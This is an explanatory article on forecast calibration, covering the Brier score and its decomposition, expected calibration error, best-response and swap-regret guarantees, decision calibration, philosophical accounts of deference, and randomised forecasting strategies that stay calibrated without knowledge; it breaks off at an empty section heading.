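# Is calibration enough to trust a prediction, and when can human experts use model predictions well?

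## What calibration is and why it is offered as a reason for trust

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a person or statistical model assigns to an event before anyone knows the outcome. Weather services publish such numbers for rain, banks compute them for loan defaults, and some hospitals run software that estimates each patient's chance of developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A single forecast is almost impossible to check. A 30% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one, and nobody can run the same day again to see how often it rains. Likewise, Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) point out in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* that no two patients have exactly the same history and readings, so we can't find one patient's "true" probability by counting outcomes among identical patients.

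A collection of forecasts is easier to check than a single forecast, and calibration is a property of collections. Forecasts are calibrated if, for every probability v the forecaster uses, the event happens in a fraction v of the cases given that probability. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), which is still cited for this definition, gives the example that 30% of the events assigned a probability of 30% should occur in the long run.

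In symbols, let x stand for whatever the forecaster observes about a case, p(x) for the forecast, and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. Perfect calibration, as Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define it, is the condition

E[y | p(x) = v] = v, for every v that occurs as a forecast.

The left side is the average outcome among all cases with forecast v, which is the share of them in which the event happened. These cases can differ in every other respect, so two patients with nothing in common except a forecast of 20% count toward the same average.

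Analysts usually check calibration with a reliability table, which lists past forecast probabilities in order and shows how often the event occurred for each. "Reliability" is an older word for calibration. Forecasters rarely repeat a probability often enough for a useful count, so analysts group similar forecasts into bins and settle for approximate calibration, as the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) notes in *Calibration for everyone and every decision maybe*. At the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950) made an early table of this kind for *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, comparing 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed.

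| Forecast probability of rain | Share of cases with rain |
|---|---|
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, so the forecasts were informative. But it rained only half the time after forecasts of 80% or more. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

### Two calibrated forecasters

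Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days, so the base rate, meaning the overall frequency of the event, is 0.3. Forecaster A says 30% every day. Forecaster B says 10% on 60 days and 60% on the other 40.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| B | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| B | 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

Both are perfectly calibrated, and yet A could have produced the whole series from a climate almanac without once looking at the sky.

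The Brier score, named after the author of the 1950 paper, separates the two. In its common form it is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. A is off by 0.7 on each of the 30 wet days and by 0.3 on each of the 70 dry ones, which gives (30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09) / 100 = 0.21. For B, the 60 days at 10% contribute 6 × 0.81 + 54 × 0.01 = 5.4 and the 40 days at 60% contribute 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 9.6, for a score of 0.15. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles everything. His own example also had rain on three occasions in ten, and a constant forecast of 0.3 scored 0.42.)

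Where does B's advantage come from? Allan Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variance of the outcome.

Calibration error and resolution are both computed by grouping the cases by forecast. The calibration error is the squared gap between each forecast and the frequency observed after it, averaged over all cases. Resolution is the squared gap between each observed frequency and the base rate, averaged in the same way. It measures how well the forecaster separates cases with different chances of the outcome. The variance of the outcome is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It depends only on the weather, and Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in weather forecast verification, remark that it has nothing to do with forecast quality.

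A has no calibration error and no resolution, so A's score is the variance, 0.21. B also has no calibration error, but its resolution is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.06, so its score is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15.

A third forecaster, C, sorts the days exactly as B does but exaggerates, saying 0% on the 60 drier days and 80% on the 40 wetter ones.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Variance of outcome | Brier score |
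|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.172 |

C is miscalibrated but still beats A. C is also easy to correct, because anyone who has kept a record of its forecasts and their outcomes can read "0%" as 10% and "80%" as 60%, which gives B's forecasts. Relabelling doesn't help with A, because A always gives the same forecast. Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical correction can always repair calibration, at least in principle, but cannot create resolution.

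So calibration does not imply that a forecast is informative. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, notes that a forecaster who states the true probability given everything observed is calibrated, and so is one who ignores every observation and repeats the base rate. Brier already warned that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, since one must also know how often the forecaster gives probabilities close to 0 or 1. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, writes that calibration tells you "how many events will occur, without telling you which ones". A's forecasts add up to 100 × 0.3 = 30 rainy days and B's to 60 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.6 = 30. Both totals are right, but only B's forecasts indicate which days are more likely to be rainy.

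### How far from calibrated

Real forecasters are never exactly calibrated, and the most popular measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average absolute gap between forecast and observed frequency, with each forecast weighted by how often it occurs:

ECE = Σ Pr[p(x) = v] × |E[y | p(x) = v] − v|, summed over all forecasts v.

For A and B this is 0. For C it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14, so C's numbers are off by 14 percentage points on average.

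One problem with ECE is that it can jump when the forecasts barely change, as in this weather example adapted from Gopalan and Hu. Suppose it rains on half the days and a forecaster always says 50%. ECE is 0. If the forecaster instead says 49.9% on the days that turn out dry and 50.1% on the days that turn out wet, the forecasts are far more informative and each has changed by only a tenth of a percentage point. But ECE jumps to 0.499, because it never rains on the 49.9% days and always rains on the 50.1% days.

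ECE is also hard to estimate. If every case gets a slightly different forecast, each forecast has only one outcome to compare it with, and the observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. Grouping forecasts into bins avoids this, but the estimate then depends on the choice of bins. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) describes a trade-off. A low ECE gives a user some assurance about decisions, but it is hard to establish from data that ECE is low. An alternative based on the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated forecaster is easier to bound from data, but models that do well on it can still lead to poor decisions. The paper proposes a compromise that checks calibration over ranges of forecasts instead of at single values. For a hospital buying software, "this model is calibrated" is therefore a claim about one measure on one set of past cases.

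### Why anyone would trust a calibrated forecast

Many people treat calibration as a mark of trustworthiness, even though A is calibrated and nearly useless. In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) observe that researchers commonly associate accuracy with the usefulness of a forecast and calibration with its trustworthiness. They find two main justifications for the second association.

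One reason to trust calibrated forecasts is that they match how often events happen on average, so a reader can take them at face value. C's forecasts contain all the information in B's, but a reader needs the record to translate them. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives a similar case, in which a forecaster says 0.4 and 0.6 when the frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8. A user who watches for long enough learns to read 0.4 as 0.2 and 0.6 as 0.8. Calibrated forecasts don't need this translation, which matters most to someone new to the forecaster.

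The other reason to trust calibrated forecasts is that they let people estimate their losses in advance. Suppose a builder loses 1,000 dollars on every wet day. A's and B's forecasts are equally good for estimating the total loss, because both imply 30 wet days and a loss of 30,000 dollars, which is what the builder actually loses.

There is a condition, however, and Höltgen spells it out: the forecasts must add up correctly within each set of cases that have the same stakes. Suppose rain costs the builder 5,000 dollars on the 20 days when the crew pours concrete and 1,000 dollars on the other 80. A's forecasts imply 6 wet concrete days and 24 other wet days, for a loss of 54,000 dollars. If 12 of the 30 wet days happen to be concrete days, the real loss is 78,000 dollars. A was calibrated over the hundred days and not over the twenty that mattered most. (Multicalibration, a stronger property,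 requires calibration within many such groups at once.)

A third argument, now the most prominent in computer science, is that people who base a decision only on a calibrated forecast can do no better than act as if it were true. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) gives this theorem as one reason calibration is considered a "foundational goal" of trustworthy machine learning. The paper also notes that full calibration is rare in practice, and cites measured departures from it in systems ranging from image classifiers to large language models.

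Some of calibration's reputation is less well founded. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a blog post published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, traces how the idea changed as it moved between fields. Papers from around the 1980s treated calibration as one of several ways to judge forecasts, and they already gave the example of a forecaster who is calibrated but useless because they only repeat the base rate. In the 2010s, an influential paper on neural networks linked calibration to safety, suggesting that a diagnostic system should hand a patient over to a doctor when its confidence is low.

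The post objects that choosing the right patients to hand over takes discrimination, the ability to tell likely errors from likely successes, which is close to what resolution measures. A classifier that is right on half of all images and reports 50% confidence on every one is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which images to pass on. Another classifier reports 90% confidence on half the images, where it is right 80% of the time, and 70% on the other half, where it is right 20% of the time. It is badly overconfident, but passing on every image below 80% confidence works well. Someone has to check past answers to find that rule, though. A hospital that wanted 80% accuracy and trusted the reported confidence, which averages 80%, would have kept all the images and been right on half.

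### The question for experts

In a post of 1 November 2024, Hullman discussed two statements from the technical literature that the best policy is to treat calibrated predictions as correct. Both statements assume that the decision-maker knows nothing about the case except the prediction. Hullman wrote that a reader could easily conclude from them that "Calibration is all you ever need for good decisions," but found the claim close to a tautology under that assumption.

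Expecting experts to follow a model's predictions blindly also conflicts with how organisations use models, since there would then be little point in having the experts. Hospitals that adopt a model generally keep the doctor, partly because people believe the doctor has information the model lacks. A doctor talking to a patient may pick up details, or signs such as mood, that never reach the database. Hullman calls the expectation that experts know more a "folk belief" and leaves open whether the evidence supports it. Another reason to keep the doctor is doubt about the model itself. Hullman expects that developers still commonly check calibration before experts start to use a model and only sporadically afterwards, so someone has to notice when the model's assumptions no longer hold.

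How useful calibration is therefore depends on circumstances that its definition leaves out. The user may have only the prediction, or may also have private information, meaning facts about the case that the model lacks. The forecaster may be calibrated because it understands the subject, or only because its predictions were adjusted to match its past record. Some predictions, unlike a rain forecast, can affect the outcome, as when a doctor's prognosis changes the treatment and with it the patient's chances. Users also don't always give a prediction the weight they should.

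## A user who knows only the forecast: the umbrella decision

Suppose someone decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella and knows nothing about the day's weather except the forecast. Carrying the umbrella on a dry day causes a loss of 0.4, in units of nuisance, and getting caught in the rain without it causes a loss of 0.6. The other two combinations cause no loss. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.4 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.6 × p without it. These are equal at p = 0.4, so the user should carry the umbrella whenever p is at least 0.4. The best response to a forecast is the action that would be best on average if the forecast were the true probability, which here means carrying the umbrella when the forecast is 40% or more.

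Forecaster A from the previous section forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, so A's user never carries an umbrella, gets wet on 30 days in 100 and has an average loss of 30 × 0.6 / 100 = 0.18. Forecaster B forecasts 10% on 60 days and 60% on the other 40. B's user carries an umbrella only on those 40 days, gets wet on 6 of the other 60 and carries it needlessly on 16 of the 40, for an average loss of (6 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.10.

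Could either user do better by second-guessing the forecaster? A's user could carry every day, but that costs 0.28. B's user has four possible rules:

| Rule for using B's forecasts | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Carry at 60%, not at 10% (best response) | 0.10 |
| Never carry | 0.18 |
| Always carry | 0.28 |
| Carry at 10%, not at 60% | 0.36 |

Both users lose the least by taking the forecasts at face value, and their losses match what the forecasts imply. A's 30% forecast implies a loss of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 every day. B's forecasts imply a loss of 0.06 on the 10% days and 0.16 on the 60% days, which averages 0.10.

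Forecaster C, who exaggerates B's forecasts to 0% and 80%, leads this user to the same actions as B and so to the same loss of 0.10. But C's forecasts imply a loss of only 0.032, so the user is unprepared for most of the actual loss. C's forecasts would also lead some other users to choose badly. A user who hates carrying things, with a loss of 0.7 for carrying an umbrella needlessly and 0.3 for getting wet, should carry one only when the chance of rain is at least 70%. This user carries one when C forecasts 80%, but it rains on only 60% of those days. The user's average loss is 0.13, compared with 0.09 for never carrying an umbrella.

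### The theorem and its proof

The general result covers any decision. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a when the outcome is y, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Losses fit the scale after a change of sign and a shift.) If the event has probability p, the average utility of a is

u(a, p) = p × u(a, 1) + (1 − p) × u(a, 0),

and the best response BR(p) is the action that makes this largest. Let π be any other rule that picks an action from the forecast alone. In the form that Collina and colleagues give, the theorem states that if the expected calibration error is at most ε, then

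E[u(BR(p), y)] ≥ E[u(π(p), y)] − 2ε, for every rule π.

The proof compares the real world with an imaginary one, which they call Optimistica, where every forecast is the true probability.

1. Take all the cases with the same forecast p, and let q be the share of them in which the event happened. A rule that uses only the forecast picks the same action a in all these cases, so its average utility there is u(a, q).
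2. In Optimistica the average utility in the same cases would be u(a, p). The difference is |q − p| × |u(a, 1) − u(a, 0)|, which is at most |q − p| because utilities lie between 0 and 1. The average of |q − p| over all cases is the expected calibration error. So moving any rule from one world to the other changes its average utility by at most ε.
3. In Optimistica no rule beats the best response, by definition.
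4. In the real world, then, the best response can fall short of its Optimistica value by at most ε, and π can exceed its own by at most ε. The gap between them is at most 2ε.

With perfect calibration, ε is 0 and every rule has the same average utility in both worlds. This is why A's and B's users could do no better, and why their losses matched what the forecasts implied.

The theorem compares ways of using one forecaster, not the gain from switching to another. In Gopalan and Hu's umbrella example, carrying an umbrella needlessly is a loss of 0.1 and getting wet is a loss of 0.9, so the user should carry an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is 10% or more. A's user and B's user both carry one every day, and both lose 0.07. B's forecasts are more informative, but they never go below 10%, so the extra information doesn't change what this user does.

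### Swap regret

Someone looking back over a year of umbrella decisions could ask whether, on the days they carried it, they would have been better off on average leaving it at home, and the reverse for the days they left it. Swap regret is the most they could have gained by such consistent replacements:

swap regret = max over σ of E[u(σ(a), y) − u(a, y)].

Here a is the action taken and σ is any function that assigns each action a replacement, possibly the same one. If a doctor has no swap regret, antibiotics were the best choice on average for the patients who got antibiotics, and surgery was the best choice on average for the patients who had surgery. C's user with the 70% threshold has a swap regret of 0.04, which is the gain from replacing every "carry" with "leave at home".

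A forecaster is calibrated if and only if no user who best-responds to the forecasts has any swap regret, whatever the decision. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces this equivalence to work by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1997.

One direction follows from the theorem. Best-responding and then swapping is a rule that uses only the forecast, so with a calibrated forecaster it cannot beat best-responding alone. For the converse, we need a decision that exposes any miscalibration. In one such decision, the user names a number a between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss of (a − y)². The best response to p is to name p, so each forecast leads to a different action. If the event follows forecast v with some other frequency q, replacing v with q lowers the average loss in those cases by (q − v)². For C, replacing 0% with 10% and 80% with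 60% lowers the average loss by 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.022, which is the calibration error in C's Brier score.

A weaker standard, external regret, only compares the user's choices with taking one fixed action every time. Some miscalibrated forecasters pass it. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* has an example, which I will call forecaster D here only for want of a name

D forecasts a 25% chance of rain on half of all days, which all turn out dry, and 75% on the other half, which all turn out wet. Whatever the costs, a user who takes D at face value does at least as well as they would by doing the same thing every day. But D is not calibrated, and in the number-naming decision, replacing 25% with 0 and 75% with 1 would save 0.0625 per day.

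### Is the result a tautology?

Jessica Hullman (2024) writes in *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* that the result can seem to "border on tautological", and the proof largely supports this. When calibration is perfect, the proof needs little more than the definition. Among cases with forecast v, the event happens in a fraction v of them, so the action that is best at probability v is best for those cases.

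A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing who will use the forecasts or what they stand to lose, and the theorem holds for all of those users. Zhao, Kim and colleagues, in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), describe a company that supplies one model of skin disease to many healthcare providers. The providers have different treatments available and different losses, and both can change over time. The company can't train a model for every provider, but a calibrated model would suit them all. The forecasts also don't have to be the true probabilities. B's forecasts show that the chance of rain varies from day to day, so A's constant 30% is wrong about individual days, but a user who has only A's forecasts still does best by acting on them.

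Accuracy doesn't protect the user in the same way. C has a better Brier score than A, but the user with the 70% threshold who takes the forecasts at face value loses 0.13 with C and only 0.09 with A. If a forecaster is calibrated, taking its forecasts at face value is never worse on average than ignoring them, because ignoring them is one of the rules π that the theorem covers.

Hullman's objection does refute the claim that calibration is all anyone needs for good decisions. The theorem doesn't cover a user who has information beyond the forecast, such as what they can see out of the window. It is also limited by its reliance on expected value. Kiyani and colleagues note that their own results, like much of the literature, leave out risk-averse users who care about how variable the outcomes are.

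### Measuring what miscalibration costs

The bound of 2ε is often pessimistic. Take the earlier forecaster who says 40% and 60% when the real frequencies are 20% and 80%. The expected calibration error is 0.2, but a user who carries an umbrella at 50% or more would act the same way on the corrected forecasts and loses nothing. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* therefore proposes a measure called calibration decision loss, or CDL. It is the most that any user could gain from having the forecasts corrected, over all decisions with utilities between 0 and 1. The paper proves that

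ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

For C, with an ECE of 0.14, this puts the worst loss somewhere between 0.02 and 0.28.

Like ECE, CDL is hard to estimate from a sample. Bairaktari and colleagues show why with a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite sample every forecast is different, so each has a single outcome. In the number-naming decision, a user with hindsight can replace each forecast with the outcome that followed it, which appears to reduce the loss by at least 1/9 per case even though the true regret is zero. More data doesn't help, because the new forecasts are all different too.

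Earlier work avoided this problem by counting only some swaps, such as those that never reverse the order of the forecasts. Bairaktari and colleagues allow every swap but have the user round the forecast to a grid, such as multiples of 1/8, and then choose the best action as if the rounded number were the true probability. Many cases then share each rounded forecast, so we can use their outcomes to check whether it is about right.

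Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), uses a grid that balances two errors, since a coarse grid distorts the forecasts and a fine one leaves too few cases at each point. If SCDL is at most α, a user who rounds to the matching grid has a swap regret of at most 4α in any decision with utilities between 0 and 1. The error in estimating SCDL from T cases shrinks roughly as 1/√T, compared with 1/∛T for a binned version of ECE that offers a similar guarantee. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 cases for SCDL and a million for the binned ECE. In the paper's experiments, SCDL, unlike an earlier measure limited to order-preserving swaps, still tracked swap regret when the best correction reversed the order of some forecasts.

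However, the guarantee applies only to users who round the forecast. Someone who acts differently at 39.9% than at 40.1% is relying on a precision that can't be confirmed from any sample.

### More than two outcomes

Full calibration is very demanding for a skin-disease model that divides its probability among several diagnoses. Among all patients who receive the same list of probabilities, each disease must occur with exactly the listed frequency. If the model rounds every probability to the nearest 10%, there are 11 different forecasts to check with two possible outcomes and 8,008 with seven. Each forecast needs enough patients for a useful count. Zhao and colleagues point out that the number of distinct forecasts can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, and the data needed to certify calibration grows with that number.

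Developers often check only for confidence calibration, which tests just the probability given to the most likely diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues showed that this gives assurance to users who either name a diagnosis or answer "I don't know" for a fixed penalty. It gives no such assurance to a doctor choosing between treatments, because that is a different decision.

Their alternative, decision calibration, requires that the loss a user computes from the forecasts equal the loss the user actually incurs, for every decision in a chosen set and every best-response rule for those decisions. A user facing one of these decisions can then do no better by borrowing the rule for another. The user also knows the average loss in advance, which matters because a hospital may never learn what happened to some of its patients. If users choose among a limited number of actions, the data required grows only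 polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes. The paper gives an algorithm that adjusts an existing model to meet the condition without increasing its squared error.

Later work uses a simpler version for a single user. For each action a, collect the cases in which a is the best response to the forecast. The average forecast in that group must equal the average outcome:

E[(y − f(x)) × 1{a is the best response to f(x)}] = 0, for every action a,

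where f(x) is the list of forecast probabilities, y marks the outcome that occurred, and the factor 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A doctor with three treatments needs three such checks instead of 8,008. The checks are enough to rule out swap regret. Among the patients for whom the forecasts favour antibiotics, the average outcome is the same in the real world as in Optimistica, so antibiotics and every alternative have the same average utility in both. Antibiotics are the best choice for this group in Optimistica, and therefore also in reality.

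Ruling out swap regret is still a weaker guarantee than the original theorem gives, as forecaster D shows. Suppose a user loses 0.8 by carrying an umbrella needlessly and 0.2 by getting wet. D's forecasts of 25% and 75% are both below this user's 80% threshold, so the user never carries an umbrella. The average forecast is 50% and it rains on half the days, so D is decision-calibrated for this user. The average loss is 0.10, and swapping "never carry" for "always carry" would raise it to 0.40. But carrying only when D forecasts 75% would reduce the loss to zero. No swap can produce that rule, because the user took the same action on both kinds of day.

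### Acting cautiously on partial calibration

Should the user have found the better rule? Kiyani and colleagues consider a cautious user who knows the forecast and which calibration checks it passes, but has no record of outcomes. Let q(v) be the true frequencies after forecast v, and let Q be the set of all functions q that would pass the checks. The user picks the rule with the highest average utility in the worst of these possible worlds:

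choose the rule π that maximises the minimum, over q in Q, of E[u(π(f(x)), q(f(x)))].

Without any checks, q could be anything, and the user should ignore the forecast and pick the action with the best worst case. With full calibration, q(v) = v is the only possibility, and the user should best-respond to the forecast. Kiyani and colleagues prove that best-responding becomes the right cautious rule as soon as the forecasts are decision-calibrated, and that adding further checks does not change this.

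D's user illustrates the proof. Never carrying an umbrella has an average loss of 0.10 in every world that passes the check, because it rains on half the days in all of them. No rule can have a better worst case, because no rule does better than 0.10 in the world where D's forecasts are exactly right. Carrying at 75% has no loss in the actual world, but its average loss would be 0.125 if the forecasts were exactly right and 0.50 if it rained only after forecasts of 25%. The user can't tell these worlds apart without a record of outcomes. A record would soon show that it always rains after D forecasts 75%, so caution would no longer be a reason to leave the umbrella at home on those days.

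If the forecasts are not decision calibrated, the cautious rule is a best response to an adjusted forecast. In the simplest case, the forecaster is right on average within each of several bins, and the user should act on the bin's average instead of the exact forecast. If forecasts between 30% and 50% average 38%, the user with the 40% threshold should leave the umbrella at home even when the forecast is 45%.

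Kiyani and colleagues measured how much a decision-maker loses by being cautious in two simulated decisions, staffing a bike-sharing service and investing in Californian housing. They used models trained to minimise squared error, which pass one calibration check more or less automatically, and derived the cautious rule from that check.

| Average utility | Best response | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
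| Bikes, ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bikes, worst case for best response | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing, ordinary test data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, worst case for best response | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The cautious rule does about 0.01 worse than the best response in ordinary conditions and between 0.01 and 0.02 better in the worst ones. Those worst cases were constructed to make the best response do badly, so the figures don't show how often a real user would face one. A user who expects conditions to stay as they are has little reason to use the cautious rule.

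### Deference as handing over decisions

Philosophers have reached a similar result by asking what it means to defer to an expert. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose a principle they call Value, which says that a person defers to an expert when, for any decision, they would rather base it on the expert's opinions than their own.

An older principle, Reflection, tells the person to adopt the expert's probability on learning what it is. For rain, it requires

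π(rain | the expert's probability is v) = v,

where π now stands for the person's own probabilities. This has the same form as the definition of calibration, with the person's beliefs in place of observed frequencies. Reflection implies Value by much the same argument as the best-response theorem. Whatever the expert's opinion turns out to be, the person would share it on learning it, and so would agree with the expert's choice. Averaged over all the opinions the expert might hold, the expert's choices are at least as good as any option the person could pick unaided. Dorst and colleagues prefer Value because Reflection breaks down for experts who doubt their own expertise. Learning that someone is the expert is then a piece of information that the expert's own probabilities don't fully take into account.

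For an expert without such doubts, Value also implies Reflection if the decisions can be about anything. Suppose a person would move only to 70% on hearing the expert say 75%, and the expert is offered a bet that costs 72 cents, pays a dollar if it rains, and is void unless the expert says 75%. The expert would take the bet, but the person would expect to lose money on it, so they wouldn't want the expert to accept it.

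That bet depends on the expert's opinion as well as on the weather. If the decisions depend only on whether it rains, a person can prefer the expert's choices without matching the expert's numbers. *Local Trust*, a blog post based on the paper, gives the example of a forecaster called Alice.

| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | Chance of rain given the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
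| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

The overall chance of rain is 40%. Alice is slightly overconfident when she forecasts 75%, since it then rains 70% of the time, but a person who knows all this should still prefer her decisions to the ones they would make without her forecast, for any bet on rain. For example, an umbrella user with a threshold of 72% loses 0.72 by carrying an umbrella needlessly and 0.28 by getting wet. Without Alice, the user never carries an umbrella and loses 0.112 on average. If Alice decides, the user carries one when she forecasts 75% or 100%, and the average loss falls to 0.100. If the user hears her forecast and corrects 75% to 70%, they carry one only when she forecasts 100%, and the average loss is 0.093.

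Alice's decisions beat the unaided ones because her forecasts are right in a looser sense, in that when she says 75% or more, the chance of rain is 75% on average. The days when she is certain make up for her overconfidence on the others. Dorst and colleagues call the general condition Total Trust: for any quantity, a person who learns that the expert's estimate is at least t will also estimate it to be at least t. They prove that Total Trust is equivalent to Value when the decisions can be about anything. For decisions about a single question, they show that Value implies Total Trust and conjecture the reverse.

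Value and external regret both compare the expert's choices with an option fixed before the person hears the forecast. Calibration is a stronger condition because it also rules out any gain from reinterpreting the forecasts. Someone can therefore have good reason to let Alice decide rather than decide unaided, and even better reason to ask for her forecast and decide themselves.

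## A forecaster who stays calibrated without knowing anything

The best-response theorem doesn't depend on how a forecaster became calibrated. But people also take a good calibration record as evidence that the forecaster understands the weather. The record is weaker evidence of that if someone who knows nothing about the weather could also produce it.

### What a Bayesian must expect

Dawid's 1982 paper, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, is about a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, including when updated on new evidence. The forecaster starts with a probability for every possible sequence of wet and dry days, and each morning announces the probability of rain given the weather so far. Dawid proved that this forecaster must give probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. If rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, the forecaster's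 expected value for the outcome minus the forecast is zero each day, whatever the weather so far. By a version of the law of large numbers, the forecaster must therefore expect the average error over a long series of 30% days to be close to zero.

The theorem holds whether a forecaster's beliefs are sensible or absurd. Someone convinced that rain follows the phases of the moon is as confident of being calibrated as a meteorologist is, but that confidence can be misplaced.

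David Oakes replied in 1985 with *Self-calibrating priors do not exist*, which proves that no rule for turning past weather into a single forecast is calibrated for every possible sequence. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple case in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Rain then follows every forecast below 50% and a dry day every other forecast, so each forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

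This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because a coherent Bayesian considers such weather practically impossible. Each day the Bayesian gives a probability of at most 1/2 to the weather that occurs, so the first 20 days together have a probability of at most about one in a million under the Bayesian's beliefs.

### Choosing the forecast at random

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster can't randomise, Nature can choose weather that makes the forecasts miscalibrated. But a forecaster who draws each day's forecast at random can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. The weather may depend on everything that happened before and on the forecaster's method, but not on that day's draw. Journals repeatedly rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it appeared seven years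 after the technical report.

The game theorist Sergiu Hart found a short proof in 1995. He sets it out in *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) roughly as follows.

1. Imagine a game over a fixed number of days between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. The forecaster may announce only multiples of 10% and wants a low calibration error at the end. The rainmaker wants a high one.
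2. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's plan, which may itself involve chance. The forecaster could then work out each day's probability of rain and round it, saying 70% only when the probability is between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, the frequency of rain should stray at most another 5 points, so it lies between 60% and 80%. The error is at most 10 points.
3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every plan. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the forecaster also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of the plans, without knowing which one the rainmaker has chosen.

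Step 3 is valid because each player has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. Without that justification, it would look like a fallacy. Every child has a mother, as Hart notes, but it doesn't follow that one woman is the mother of all children.

Hart also shows that, even in the worst possible weather, the forecaster needs at most N³ days to bring its average error down to 1/N. That is 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points and a million days, or about 2,700 years, for an error of one point. Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026) report in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* that researchers first improved on this rate in 2025, and only slightly.

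### The bookkeeping

The minimax proof shows that a strategy exists without saying what it is. Foster and Hart's 2021 paper supplies a very simple one.

1. For each possible forecast, keep a running gap: the number of rainy days that followed it, minus the number it implied. If the forecaster has said 60% on ten days and it rained on eight of them, the gap at 60% is +2. If it rained on six of ten days at 70%, the gap there is −1.
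2. If some forecast has a gap of zero, announce it.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has a positive gap and the upper one a negative gap. Such a pair always exists, because there can't be too little rain after forecasts of 0% or too much after forecasts of 100%.
4. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the size of their gaps. In the example, say 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3.

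Rain would improve the record at 70% and worsen the record at 60%, and a dry day would do the reverse. The probabilities in step 4 balance the two effects. Measured by the sum of the squared gaps, the record now stands at 4 + 1 = 5. With those probabilities, the sum after the next day will average 5.25 if it rains and 5.58 if it doesn't. A forecaster who simply said 60% would end up at 6.76 if it rained, and one who simply said 70% would end up at 6.89 if it stayed dry.

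Small daily increases in the sum don't stop the average error from shrinking. That would take growth with the square of the number of days, as happens when someone says 50% every day and it always rains. Some error remains because the two neighbouring forecasts are a step apart, but a finer grid reduces it. A variant that uses the average error at each forecast instead of the total gap reduces the long-run calibration error to half a grid step, or 5 percentage points if the forecasts are multiples of 10%.

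The forecaster in this procedure never checks current weather conditions. With the gaps in the example, the next forecast will be 60% or 70% whether there is a drought or a monsoon. Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting" instead of forecasting.

The draw has to stay secret until the weather is settled, because a rainmaker who saw the number first could again make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Foster and Hart address this with a weaker standard, continuous calibration, which pools forecasts that are nearly the same. Suppose a forecaster facing that rainmaker alternates between 49.9% and 50%. It rains after every 49.9% and never after 50%, so the forecaster is very badly calibrated by the usual measure. But when the two forecasts are pooled, they average about 50%, and it rains on half the days. Forecasters can meet this standard without randomising, even if they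 publish the forecast before the outcome is settled.

### Repairing a record by misreporting

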